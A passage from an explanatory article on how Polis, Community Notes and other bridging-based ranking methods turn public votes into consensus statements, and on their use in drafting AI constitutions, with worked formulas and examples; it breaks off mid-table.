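# Polis, Bridging Algorithms and the Drafting of AI Principles

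## Choosing AI principles from public votes: the basic ideas

Polis is open-source software for public consultation. Participants write short statements and vote on one another's. The software groups participants by how they voted and identifies the statements that have support in every group. Community Notes, on the social network X, applies a similar idea to notes that users attach to misleading posts. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Both are examples of bridging-based ranking, which rewards approval from people who usually disagree rather than total approvals. Since 2023, researchers and AI companies have used Polis to ask the public how an AI system should behave.

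Such tools address the problem of choosing a short list of principles from many suggestions. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 American adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" The participants sent in 1,127 suggestions. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, report that 275 remained after they removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and irrelevant proposals. Anthropic (2023) published the final list of 75 principles. The company's staff could choose the principles by hand, but the result may then reflect the staff more than the public. Letting votes decide still requires a rule for turning votes into a list, and different rules give different lists.

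A constitution for an AI is a written list of principles that developers use to train or guide a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. In Constitutional AI, the training method that popularised the term, a principle is an instruction for comparing answers. For example, the 2023 project turned the public suggestion "AI should be respectful" into "Choose the response that is most respectful." A model applies the instruction to pairs of possible answers, and its choices are then used to steer the training. Such documents have since become more elaborate. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a long text that explains the reasons behind them and sets priorities for when they conflict. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its counterpart, the Model Spec, around five underlying values (*An updated Model Spec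 for more capable and beneficial AI*). A vote on short statements suits the older format better than the newer one, because it produces separate rules without reasons or priorities.

### A Polis session from the participant's side

Before anyone votes, the organiser (the person or body that runs the consultation) writes a brief prompt and usually some seed statements, so that the first participants have something to vote on. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), the developers' paper on their method, notes that seed statements also help to set the tone.

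A participant who follows the link sees one statement on a card and three choices: agree, disagree or pass. In a consultation about chatbots, the card might read "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible", one of the 21 seed statements in the Anthropic project. After the participant chooses, another statement appears. The order is only partly random, because the software makes some statements more likely than others to come up next, a step known as routing. People can stop whenever they like. They don't have to vote on every statement to count, according to The Computational Democracy Project's *Participants*, a help page from the non-profit that maintains Polis.

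In a large consultation, hardly anyone sees every statement. In the biggest Polis conversation mentioned in The Computational Democracy Project's *FAQ*, more than 33,000 people in Germany cast nearly two million votes on 1,000 statements. On average, each person voted on about 60 statements, or 6% of the total. In the Anthropic project, participants cast an average of 34 votes each, while 275 statements passed moderation (the organiser's acceptance or rejection of what participants submit). Any figure for how the participants as a whole view a statement is therefore an estimate based on those who saw it.

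Participants can also write a new statement of up to 140 characters in a box further down the screen. A user guide by the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion UK advises including only one idea, because people who agree with only half of a statement do not know how to vote. Polis then shows the statement to other participants, either immediately or, under strict moderation, after the organiser approves it. Most people never write one. The Computational Democracy Project counts roughly ten voters for every person who does. Some organisers deliberately make it harder to add statements. Huang and colleagues required participants to cast 30 votes first, which reduced repeats and nonsense.

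Polis has no reply button, so someone who dislikes a statement can vote against it or write a rival one but cannot answer its author. The developers chose this design to deprive trolls of a target, and it also means that people exchange few reasons on the screen. Organisers can turn on a map that shows participants where they stand relative to others and which statements divide the groups. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Polis*, organisers usually then take both the consensus statements and the divisive ones to a further discussion, outside the software, among citizens, interested parties or decision-makers. Using the top statements directly as rules for an AI skips that discussion.

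### Community Notes in outline

Community Notes began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, a pilot on Twitter (now X). Any enrolled contributor can write a note that adds a source or missing context to a post that seems misleading. Other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. If enough contributors from what X calls "different points of view" rate it helpful, everyone who sees the post also sees the note beneath it. X's staff cannot edit notes.

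The company does not need to ask contributors about their politics, because the software infers their viewpoints from how they rated earlier notes. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), a paper by the Twitter team that built the system, explains why the team replaced an earlier version, which recommended any note that at least 84% of its raters found helpful. People who follow a post's author are more likely than others to rate notes on it, so a misleading note could pass if it suited the beliefs of most of its raters. Outside researchers had also found the old rule open to coordinated abuse. Under the replacement, a note's score reflects approval that the raters' viewpoints and general leniency do not explain.

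The programme has grown from 7,544 raters in its first 45 weeks to roughly 1.3 million contributors in November 2025. The research organisation ISD cites the later figure in *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), but found that activity had stayed fairly flat for two years. Meta's *Community Notes* describes the same condition for notes on its platforms, that people who have disagreed in past ratings must agree on the note.

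To represent disagreement, Polis divides participants into distinct groups and compares them, while Community Notes places raters on a continuous scale. For writing AI principles, the difference in subject matter is more important. A note makes a factual claim, so researchers can check whether the notes that pass are accurate and whether they improve readers' understanding. No such outside test exists for a statement like "The AI should protect free speech". The procedure can offer only agreement on such a statement, so the kind of agreement matters a good deal.

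### Majority support, agreement across groups, proportional representation

Suppose 100 people vote on 15 proposed rules for a chatbot, and the organiser can choose only five. Sixty of the voters want a cautious chatbot and forty want a frank one. Five rules call for caution ("The AI should refuse medical questions"), five call for frankness ("The AI should answer medical questions without warnings") and five are mild ("The AI should be polite"). Everyone agrees with every rule from their own camp and none from the other. The same 55 people agree with each mild rule, and the other 45 pass because they find it too bland to matter.

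| Kind of rule (five of each) | Agree, cautious camp (60 people) | Agree, frank camp (40 people) | Agree, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Frank | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Mild | 33 | 22 | 55 |

An organiser who goes by majority support picks the rules with the most votes. The final list then includes all five cautious rules, and forty people agreed with none of the rules on it.

An organiser who selects for agreement across groups looks at each rule's support within each camp, and a rule fails if either camp rejects it. The mild rules rank first, with 55% support in each camp, even though every cautious rule has more votes in total.

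Under proportional representation, a group with a shared view gets a portion of the list that matches its size. Here, the list would have three cautious rules and two frank ones.

Each list has a drawback. The majority list leaves out the smaller camp's views. The cross-group list leaves out everything the two camps disagreed on, and 45 people endorsed nothing on it. The proportional list represents both camps but may contain instructions for the same chatbot both to refuse medical questions and to answer them. Unlike a parliament, which can seat members who oppose each other, a model trained on conflicting instructions needs a further rule for deciding between them.

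These goals are easy to confuse because a statement that wins a majority in every group also wins a majority overall. In the Anthropic project, Huang and colleagues ranked statements by agreement across groups to guard against the "tyranny of the majority". A smaller group could therefore keep out a statement that most participants liked, though it could not get its own favourites in by itself. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a law paper, nonetheless describes the project as "a kind of rule by the majority".

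Bridging also has a wider meaning. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) define its goal as more mutual understanding and trust across divides, and stress that this does not mean making everyone believe the same things. Because this goal concerns how people relate to each other, a ranking that finds jointly approved texts may or may not serve it. In the example above, the software could pick out the politeness rule without either camp learning anything about the other.

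A vote to agree or disagree also doesn't show how much people care. One team with funding from OpenAI let participants spread voting tokens over many statements, so that they could put more weight on the ones that mattered to them. OpenAI later tried a method without votes on statements. For *Collective alignment* (2025), its researchers recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, had them rank four possible answers to each of a series of prompts, and inferred proposed changes to the Model Spec from the rankings. With this method, participants don't have to judge abstract rules, but the researchers and their models decide how the rules are worded. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not take the final proposals back to the participants.

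### How the tools reached AI

The developers of Polis began work on it in 2012. Participedia's *Polis* (2023), an entry in an online encyclopedia of public participation, traces the design to the communication problems of Iran's Green movement in 2009–10 and the Occupy Wall Street protests in 2011. In 2014 and 2015, volunteers from Taiwan's civic-technology community built vTaiwan, a consultation process on national policy, and used Polis in it to discuss regulating Uber. The Taiwanese government's interest led the developers to publish the source code in 2016.

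Twitter launched Birdwatch in the United States on 25 January 2021 and renamed it Community Notes in November 2022. The general term "bridging" dates from May 2022, when *Bridging-Based Ranking* (Ovadya, 2022), a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, proposed that platforms reward content that brings divided audiences together and named Birdwatch as an example. By November, *“Coherent Mode” for the World’s Public Square* (Megill, Barry and Small, 2022) was also applying the term to Polis, which had begun ten years earlier. The two systems were developed separately and for different purposes, before the term was applied to them.

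Public votes have been used to choose AI principles since 2023, when the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) started its Alignment Assemblies, a series of trials in public input on AI. CIP and Anthropic then trained a model on a publicly sourced constitution and announced the result that October. Public votes have not become the standard way to write such documents. When Anthropic presented Claude's 2026 constitution, it mentioned comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but no public vote.

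The evidence on these tools includes theorems, which show what a selection rule guarantees if its assumptions hold, and simulated attacks, which show what a manipulator could do to it. Case reports and the logs of deployed systems record what happened in practice but seldom establish why it happened. Experiments can isolate a cause, though in artificial settings. Data cannot settle whether a list chosen this way has any authority over people who did not vote for it, a question that democratic theorists debate.

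## How Polis turns votes into groups and consensus statements

Polis analyzes only votes. Small and colleagues point out that it does no language processing, so the same calculation would run on votes about pictures or sound recordings. Polis turns the votes into a map, divides the map into opinion groups and then scores each statement group by group, so dividing the same people differently can change which statements rank highest.

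### From votes to a map

The software arranges the votes in a vote matrix, a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agree vote counts as +1, a disagree vote as −1 and a pass as 0. The software also enters an agree vote on behalf of whoever submits a statement, according to *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026), a study of the source code and records from 119 conversations. When an organiser rejects a statement, the software sets its whole column to zero, which removes the statement's influence on the map.

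Most of the table is usually empty. Polis fills each gap with the average of the votes that statement received. If six people agree with a statement, two disagree and two pass, the average is 0.4, and Polis enters 0.4 for everyone who did not vote on it.

Polis excludes people who cast fewer than seven votes, because their rows would consist almost entirely of averages and they would clump together in the middle of the map. Small and colleagues call this threshold "somewhat arbitrary". According to Gelauff, the current code makes an exception for people who have voted on every available statement and for very small conversations. The rule can exclude many people. Close to 2,000 took part in the vTaiwan conversation about Uber, and 1,238 remained after the organisers rejected about half of the statements and the software applied the rule. Across the conversations Gelauff studied, a quarter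 of participants cast six votes or fewer in their first session.

Each remaining row is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per statement. Nobody can picture 98 dimensions, but many of them overlap. Someone who agrees that Uber drivers are safer than taxi drivers will probably also agree that Uber is already sufficiently regulated, so one number for "attitude to Uber" captures much of the information in both votes. Principal components analysis, a standard statistical method, finds such numbers. It finds the direction in which the points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread. Polis keeps these two directions and discards the rest.

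In the Uber conversation, the first direction accounted for 22% of the variation in votes and separated supporters of Uber from opponents. The second accounted for 6.2% and mainly reflected attitudes to regulation. The map therefore left out more than 70% of the variation. Some of that was surely noise, but the map cannot show how much.

People who voted on few statements would still land near the middle, since the filled-in averages make them look typical. To correct for this, Polis multiplies each person's distance from the centre by

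$$\sqrt{C / C_p}$$

where $C$ is the number of statements and $C_p$ is the number on which that person voted. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements ends up twice as far out. The developers added the square root after tests in which the plain ratio pushed people too far out on the strength of a few votes.

Small and colleagues also disclosed that a bug in this step made the software count rejected statements as if everyone had voted on them. Suppose a conversation has 200 statements, the organiser rejects 150, and one person votes on 10 of the other 50. The factor should be about 2.2, but the bug reduced it to about 1.1, so heavy moderation nearly cancelled the correction. The developers said in 2021 that a later release would fix the bug.

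### Dividing the map into opinion groups

Polis forms the groups with k-means clustering, where k is the number of groups. The method starts with k centres on the map and assigns each person to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its people, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Polis first runs this with 100 small clusters, mainly to reduce the data it sends to people's screens, and then combines those clusters into the final groups.

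The software tries every number of groups from two to five, or up to a lower maximum in very small conversations, and picks the number with the best silhouette coefficient. This measure compares how close people are to their own group with how close they are to the nearest other group, so it is high when the groups are compact and far apart. Polis changes the number of groups only after a new number has scored best four times in a row, to stop the display from flickering between solutions.

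Each recalculation also starts from the results of the previous one, so the final groups can depend on the order in which votes arrived. Gelauff could not reproduce the reported groups from the exported votes.

The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* acknowledges that there is "no one 'right way'" to detect opinion groups and that k-means can find only a narrow range of patterns. The developers prefer k-means for live use because it is fairly predictable and easy to interpret. The project's *Opinion Group* adds that the groups need not come from an algorithm. An organiser could instead define them by people's answers to a few hand-picked statements. That would make the choice of groups easier to explain but give the organiser more control over the outcome.

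### Scoring a statement

For each group, Polis estimates the chance that a member would cast a given vote on a given statement. For group $g$, statement $c$ and vote $v$, the estimate is

$$P_v(g,c) = \frac{1 + N_v(g,c)}{2 + N(g,c)}$$

Here $N_v$ is the number of people in the group who cast that vote, and $N$ is the number in the group who voted on the statement, including those who passed. The added 1 and 2 smooth the estimate. They set it at one half when nobody in the group has voted and pull it toward one half when only a few people have. If a group's only two voters both agree, the estimate is 0.75 instead of 1.

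Group-aware consensus is the product of the estimated chances of agreement in all the groups:

$$C(c) = \prod_{g} P_{\text{agree}}(g,c)$$

Suppose group A has 80 people and group B has 20, and everyone votes on two statements, X and Y.

| Statement | Agree in A (of 80) | Agree in B (of 20) | Total | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 76 | 6 | 82 | 77/82 = 0.94 | 7/22 = 0.32 | 0.30 |
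| Y | 60 | 15 | 75 | 61/82 = 0.74 | 16/22 = 0.73 | 0.54 |

X has more votes, but Y has the higher score because about three-quarters of each group support it. The developers want this result. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that even one small group united against a statement should be able to keep its score down. The developers expect the measure to favour statements with 70–80% support in every group over those that a few large groups push through.

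Passes count in the denominator, so a pass lowers the score exactly as much as a disagreement. In the earlier example of the cautious and frank camps, 33 of 60 and 22 of 40 people agreed with the bland statement that a chatbot should be polite, and the rest passed. That statement scores about 0.30, the same as X. Hardly anyone objected to it, whereas most of group B did not support X and may have strongly opposed it. An organiser cannot tell the two cases apart from the score alone and has to look at the separate counts of disagreements and passes.

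A different figure identifies the statements that set a group apart. The representativeness ratio divides the estimated chance of a vote in one group by the estimated chance of the same vote among everyone else:

$$R_v(g,c) = \frac{P_v(g,c)}{P_v(\bar g,c)}$$

where $\bar g$ means all participants outside group $g$. For agreement with X, group A's ratio is 0.94 divided by 0.32, or about 3. For Y it is about 1, so knowing that someone agreed with Y gives almost no clue to which group they belong to. If everyone in the example who did not agree with X disagreed with it, group B's ratio for disagreement is about 11. X then says more about what group B rejects than about what group A wants.

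A high ratio can come from very few votes, so Polis multiplies it by a statistic that is larger when the difference between the groups is less likely to be due to chance. When summarizing a group, it first looks for distinctive statements that members agree with, and looks for ones they reject only if it finds none.

### Choosing which statement comes next

The votes behind all these figures depend on which statements people saw. The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* lists the aims of the routing step: to show statements that help locate people on the map, that may build consensus, that are new, and that few people pass on. In the current code, as Gelauff sets it out, a statement's priority is

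$$\left[a\,(1-p)\,(1+E)\,\left(1+8\cdot 2^{-S/5}\right)\right]^2$$

where $S$ is the number of responses so far, and $a$ and $p$ are the smoothed shares of agreement and passing among all participants. $E$ is called extremity. It is the distance from the centre of the map at which someone would land if their only vote was an agreement with that statement, so a statement that separates the groups has a high value. The last factor gives new statements a boost. It starts at 9, falls to 5 after five responses and 3 after ten, and approaches 1. The higher a statement's priority, the better its odds of coming up next.

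The formula strongly favors statements that people agree with. Gelauff calculates that after ten responses, a statement that everyone agreed with has 121 times the priority of one that everyone disagreed with, if their extremity is the same. After 30 responses, the ratio is 961. Passes lower a statement's priority even more than disagreements do. By the same formula, with extremity again held constant, five disagreements in a row cut a new statement's priority to about a fourteenth, and five passes cut it to less than a four-hundredth. A few early voters can thus nearly remove a statement from circulation.

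The developers treat frequent passing as a sign of unclear or irrelevant wording, but they have discussed whether this approach also penalises expert statements that use technical language. This is a concern for a consultation on AI. For example, a proposal about how a model should handle conflicting instructions from a company and a user may confuse the first five people who see it and still be one of the more useful suggestions.

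Not every conversation used these priorities. Gelauff found that Polis gave all statements equal priority until January 2018, and again from March 2025 to July 2026 because of a bug. The Anthropic project took place between those periods, in 2023. Dates matter when comparing two consultations, because the same participants could have seen quite different statements.

### How the assumptions affect the result

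The product gives each group equal weight, whatever its size. In the example above, one more agreement from group B would raise Y's score by 0.034, compared with 0.009 for one from group A, so each person in the smaller group has nearly four times as much influence. In an interview on SayIt, a Taiwanese archive of transcripts, the interviewee recalls a Polis designer justifying the same principle for the map by saying that a group of five people should remain visible next to one of tens of thousands, so that it does not "disappear into one pixel". Chorus Labs' *Groups and consensus*, the guide to a similar tool, also says that groups get equal weight so that smaller ones have a voice. This is a good reason to show a small group on the map, but less obviously a reason to let five people hold down the score of a statement that thousands support, especially if hostile blocs can arrange to form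 their own group.

Giving groups equal weight doesn't always favour even support, either. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two groups that make up 70% and 30% of participants, and a statement that 60% of all participants approve. If 60% of each group approves, the product is 0.36 (without smoothing). If everyone in the smaller group approves but only 43% of the larger one does, the product rises to 0.43. The statement therefore scores higher even though most of the larger group does not support it. For a fixed total of approvals, the product is highest when the same number of people in each group approve, rather than the same percentage.

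How much dissent lowers a statement's score depends heavily on how the software divides voters into groups. Suppose 80 of 100 people agree with a statement. If the 20 others are spread through group A, and everyone in group B agrees, the score is 0.71. If the 20 others make up group B, the score is 0.04. The same number of people object in both cases, but they can give the statement a very low score only if the software places them in a group of their own.

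Such recognition depends on the map's two axes. In the Uber conversation, Polis found two groups, one for and one against Uber. Small and colleagues observed that the participants most opposed to regulation tended to hold extreme views for or against Uber itself. The software therefore split them between the two groups, where they could only slightly lower each group's support for regulation. Blair and colleagues object that relying on a single division may miss important splits among the participants. They propose checking a statement against many divisions. For every other statement in the conversation, their method compares support for the statement being checked among people who approve of the other statement with support among those who do not, and averages the results.

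Polis also always divides participants into at least two groups, because k-means produces as many groups as the code specifies and Polis never specifies fewer than two. If participants hold broadly similar views, the software still splits them at some point along the widest spread of opinion. The effect on the ranking may be small. When both halves support each statement at about the same rate, the score is roughly the square of overall agreement, so the statements rank in the same order as in a majority vote. But a report that "both groups agreed" is easy to misread, because it suggests that the statement bridged a divide that may not have existed.

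More groups also mean lower scores, because each group adds another factor below one. If 85% of every group supports a statement, then (ignoring the smoothing) the score is 0.72 with two groups, 0.61 with three and 0.44 with five. An organiser who accepts every statement above 0.5 would accept this one with two or three groups but reject it with five, even though support within each group is the same. Taking the square root with two groups, the cube root with three and so on would give 0.85 each time. Two groups are the most common result, reported in 85 of the 114 conversations for which Gelauff had a group count.

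The number of groups can also change the order of the statements, and taking a root of the product doesn't correct this. Suppose 90% of group A and 60% of group B support one proposal, while 70% of A and 80% of B support another. Without smoothing, the second proposal leads by 0.56 to 0.54. If the software then splits group A into two parts that each vote as A did, A's opinion enters the product twice, and the first proposal leads by 0.49 to 0.39, even though nobody has changed their vote. The Computational Democracy Project, which develops Polis, acknowledges that the score "can vary significantly" with the choice of opinion groups.

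Missing votes cause trouble earlier, when Polis determines people's positions and groups. Polis fills each gap with the statement's average, which treats people who did not vote on the statement as typical of those who did. If everyone who did not agree with X in the example disagreed, X's average is 0.64. Polis would give that value to a new member of group B who had not seen X, even though 14 of the group's 20 other members disagreed with it. The consensus score itself uses only real votes.

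Votes are not missing at random. People who stay longer see more of the low-priority statements, and people who arrive early miss statements submitted later. The routing formula has no term for the individual participant, so it is not designed to show a statement to one group and hide it from another, but early votes can still affect who sees it. If the first ten voters on a statement happen to belong to a group that dislikes it, its priority drops and few members of other groups will see it. Small and colleagues call their methods for handling missing votes and for routing "somewhat ad hoc", and admit that routing breaks an assumption behind their rescaling formula, since people tend to vote first on the statements that separate participants most.

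The Computational Democracy Project's documentation is more confident. *Sparse Matrix* says that missing votes do not prevent the algorithms from finding patterns, and *Semi Randomly* notes that any accepted statement can still come up for any participant at any time. Both points are fair, but neither shows that the patterns match those that complete votes would produce. Blair and colleagues tested how sensitive the results are to missing votes, using complete votes from a survey on French presidential elections and sparse data from Polis. Their own measures were much less sensitive to missing votes than Polis's single division into groups was.

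Repetition can also distort the map. Each statement has its own column, so an idea submitted in ten different wordings takes up ten columns and has more influence on the main directions than an idea submitted once. Small and colleagues report that people submit more of these near-duplicates as a conversation grows. Gelauff's early simulations suggest that the groups can change considerably when the analysis keeps track of which statements derive from earlier ones. When organisers remove duplicates, they can therefore affect who ends up in which group.

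### Red Dwarf and Polis 2.0

Other programmers have rebuilt the calculation. The best documented version is Red Dwarf, an open-source library meant to make the method easier to inspect and reuse. The company behind the consultation platform Agora sponsors it. According to Gelauff, Agora and the Finnish platform Voxit now use Red Dwarf to compute their opinion groups.

By default, the library follows Polis closely. Red Dwarf's *API Reference* gives the same smoothing, representativeness ratio and product, and the same range of two to five groups. But an organiser can also fix the number of groups, or replace principal components with the newer mapping methods PaCMAP and LocalMAP, in which case the code does not rescale the positions of people who voted little. Another option, HDBSCAN, forms groups from dense regions of the map instead of dividing everyone among a set number of centres, and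 can leave some people outside every group. An organiser can use these options to check whether a consensus statement still holds under a different analysis, but could also try several and report the most convenient one, unless they commit to a method in advance.

Red Dwarf also multiplies the groups' rates of disagreement together, so it can identify statements that every group rejects. This is useful for AI rules because a rejected proposal, such as "The AI should flatter its users", may show as much common ground as an accepted one. The second product also helps distinguish opposition from indifference, which the standard score does not.

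The library's list of "consensus statements", however, does not use groups. A statement qualifies if more than half of all its voters agree, or more than half disagree, and the result passes a statistical test. The library lists up to five statements of each kind and counts even people with fewer than seven votes. Polis's own display has a similar list of majority opinions. Such a list would rank X above Y, the reverse of their order by group-aware consensus. When a report says that Polis found consensus on a statement, the reader needs to know which of the two measures it means.

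Polis 2.0 changes how text is handled as well as votes. In the presentation *Pol.is and the Quest for Public Deliberation at Scale*, Wright (2024), who has run Polis consultations in New Zealand, describes reports that a language model writes during the conversation. Further plans include a model that recommends which statements to accept and one that helps participants with their wording. *Polis 2.0 Pipeline*, a community tutorial from valency-anndata, includes a separate procedure for processing statements. Wright hopes the additions will reduce the slow work of moderation and analysis. They also mean that votes are no longer the only input shaping the output. An organiser can recalculate a group-aware consensus score from the vote counts, but checking a model's summary requires rereading the statements.

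## How Community Notes and other bridging rankings score a statement

A bridging ranking requires an estimate of who usually disagrees with whom. Polis and Community Notes infer this from votes, while some organisers ask participants which group they belong to. The two methods can rank different statements highest.

### Approval from opposing sides as a stand-in for bridging

The goal of bridging, as Ovadya and Thorburn define it, is more understanding and trust across divides, which is hard to measure for a single statement. Most systems therefore score an item highly if people who would normally disagree both approve of it, which Ovadya and Thorburn call diverse approval. They regard this as a rule of thumb with limited evidence behind it, and note that it may reward shallow content such as cat memes.

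YourView, a forum that ran in Australia before the 2013 election, scored people as well as policies. Participants gained credibility when their comments won support from people who disagreed with them on the issue, and support from credible opponents counted for more. A platform could instead survey users about their feelings towards the opposing party and favour items that seem to improve them. This would come closer to the goal of bridging, but few users would answer such surveys often, so the software would have to predict most of the answers.

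Any system that relies on diverse approval also needs a way to represent the divides between people. An organiser can fix the groups in advance, for example by age or nationality. Everyone can then see which groups had to agree, but the ranking misses any division the organiser did not think of. Software can instead find clusters in the votes, as Polis does, though someone near the edge of a cluster then counts as a full member. Community Notes uses a continuous scale, which can record that a person leans only slightly to one side. Both of these methods infer divides from votes, which show that people differ but not whether the difference matters. Ovadya and Thorburn contrast deep political divisions with the harmless difference between librarians and people who like fishing.

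### The Community Notes model

Community Notes uses matrix factorisation, which explains a table of ratings by a few hidden numbers for each rater and each note. Film recommendation services use the method to predict what a particular person will like, whereas Community Notes uses it to give each note a single score. A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The model predicts the rating that rater $u$ gives note $n$ as

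$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

The overall mean, $\mu$, reflects how readily people rate notes as helpful. The rater intercept, $i_u$, is positive for a lenient rater and negative for a harsh one. The factors $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on the same scale of viewpoint. Their product raises the predicted rating when both are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. For a note at 0.5, the product adds 0.2 to the predicted rating from a rater at 0.4 and subtracts 0.2 from that of a rater at −0.4. The note intercept, $i_n$, is the helpfulness that the other terms don't account for, and it serves as the note's score.

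The viewpoint scale has no preset meaning. On X, negative values correspond to left-leaning rating patterns and positive values to right-leaning ones (Li and Bakker, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, 2026).

Under the basic rule, a note qualifies for publication only if its intercept is above 0.4 and its factor lies between −0.5 and 0.5, according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

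Suppose the overall mean is 0.2, every rater intercept is 0, and the raters fall into two camps with factors of +1 and −1. If both camps rate a note 1, the model must satisfy

$$0.2 + i_n + f_n = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.2 + i_n - f_n = 1$$

The solution is an intercept of 0.8 and a factor of 0, so the note qualifies. If the first camp rates a note 1 and the second rates it 0, the right-hand side of the second equation becomes 0 and the solution is an intercept of 0.3 and a factor of 0.5, so the note stays hidden.

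These equations don't include the number of raters in each camp. If nine raters in ten belong to the approving camp, the note has 90% support, but its intercept is still 0.3. The model attributes the extra support to the raters' shared viewpoint.

### Why the model penalises large numbers

The ratings do not always determine the hidden numbers. Suppose only the +1 camp rates a third note, and everyone in it gives a 1. The note's intercept and factor must then add up to 0.8, but any split fits the data. The note could appeal to everyone (intercept 0.8, factor 0) or only to that camp (intercept 0, factor 0.8).

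Regularisation, a penalty on large values, settles the matter. In the form given by Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, the software minimises

$$\sum_{u,n}\Big(e_{un}^2 + \lambda_f\,[f_n^2 + f_u^2] + \lambda_i\,[\mu^2 + i_n^2 + i_u^2]\Big)$$

Here $e_{un}$ is the difference between rater $u$'s actual and predicted ratings of note $n$, and the sum covers every rating. The other terms are penalties. In the 2022 version that Wojcik and colleagues describe, $\lambda_i$ is 0.15 and $\lambda_f$ is 0.03, so the penalty on intercepts is five times as heavy. With the mean and the rater factors held fixed, the third note gets an intercept of about 0.13 and a factor of about 0.65, and stays hidden. If the two penalties were swapped, the intercept would be about 0.65 and the factor about 0.13, and the note would be shown even though nobody from the other camp had rated it. The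 Twitter team chose the heavier penalty on intercepts because they considered showing a poor note worse than missing a good one.

Li and Bakker write that the penalty on a note's intercept is the same however many ratings the note receives, so a few ratings are not enough to push the score far from zero. This does not quite match the formula above, which adds the penalty again with every rating and so would remove the effect. In practice a note needs about ten ratings to qualify, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

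Truong and colleagues tested how well the algorithm recovers the hidden numbers by generating artificial ratings from known values, using the model's own assumptions and only honest raters. When all 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm left only 1.3% of the helpful notes unpublished. When each note had about as many ratings as notes on X do, it left more than 40% of them unpublished in every condition tested. Too few ratings can therefore keep a good statement out even if no one objects to it.

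### The rule in the deployed system

The thresholds have changed little. Wojcik and colleagues labelled notes helpful at an intercept of 0.40 or more and not helpful at −0.08 or less, and treated those in between as needing more ratings. Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes at X, still give 0.40 as the usual threshold and confirm that the live system uses a single factor. X has added other checks, including one for groups of accounts that rate together and a waiting period for notes that provisionally qualify.

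The 2022 system also fitted the model twice. After the first run, it gave each note a provisional label and compared raters' early ratings with those labels. It dropped raters whose early ratings matched the labels less than 66% of the time, as well as those whose own notes had scored poorly. These filters removed roughly half of the raters and half of the ratings. Truong and colleagues note that the current code still filters out raters who often disagree with the outcome.

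For factual notes, this is a defensible way to remove careless or hostile raters, but it would be much harder to justify in a vote on how an AI should behave. Someone who keeps rejecting statements that both camps like may simply hold an unusual view, and dropping their votes would make the remaining agreement look wider than it was.

### Max-min agreement

A simpler measure ranks each statement by its support in the group that likes it least:

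$$a_{\min}(s) = \min_{G}\, a(s,G)$$

Here $a(s,G)$ is the share of group $G$ that agrees with statement $s$. If 90% of one group, 80% of a second and 65% of a third agree, the score is the lowest share, 65%. This makes the score easy to interpret, since at least that share of every listed group agreed. The groups usually come from a questionnaire, so the organiser has to name them.

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the use of this measure alongside the Community Notes model with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. Some of the team had earlier used max-min agreement to draft policies for AI. The team worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society organisations, from April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza. They distinguished three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel,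 and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. About 100 people took part in separate dialogues for each group, and about 120 then took part in a joint one.

In each dialogue, participants wrote answers to open questions and voted on a sample of one another's answers. Software predicted the missing votes. The team then collected the answers whose max-min agreement passed a threshold. With many demographic groups, however, one low prediction for a small group could eliminate an answer that bridged the main divide. The team therefore also fitted the Community Notes model to the same votes and added answers with a high intercept and a factor near zero.

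A language model from OpenAI's GPT-4 series condensed the combined set into a few well-worded statements, and reviewers from both sides checked them. Participants then voted on every statement and ranked them. This final vote measured support for the actual text, whereas the first scores were based partly on predicted votes and came before the model changed the wording.

All five joint demands to world leaders won at least 90% agreement in every group. The five messages to residents of the region won at least 84%, with the lowest figure for a call to end the occupation and the expansion of settlements. Max-min agreement with the five demands ranged only from 90% to 94%, and the call for a ceasefire and the release of all hostages was in the middle at 92%. But when participants ranked the demands, it came first with an average score of 0.88, while no other demand exceeded 0.33. The score gives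 one point for a first place, half a point for a second and so on.

Some of the progress came from discussion. One of the Israeli group's "red lines" was any justification of the attack of 7 October 2023. At a meeting held between two of the dialogues, facilitators and others involved feared that this would also rule out explaining why the attack happened. They agreed that calling the attack morally right would cross the line but analysing its causes would not. A ranking can only order the wordings people have already submitted, so it could not have produced that distinction.

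The high agreement rates are weak evidence about Israelis and Palestinians in general, since everyone involved was already a peacebuilder. The team had no comparison group and published only selected results, to avoid inflaming the conflict. They merged the answers chosen by the two measures, so the results do not show whether either measure alone would have been enough. Konya and colleagues warn that measures based only on agreement may favour bland or abstract statements.

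### The same votes under three measures

The table below uses invented numbers for three statements and two groups to show how the measures differ. It leaves out smoothing and regularisation. For the Community Notes model, the overall mean is 0.2 and the groups' factors are +1 and −1, as before. An agreement counts as 1 and anything else as 0.

| Statement | Agree in group A | Agree in group B | Note intercept | Note factor | Group-aware consensus | Max-min agreement |
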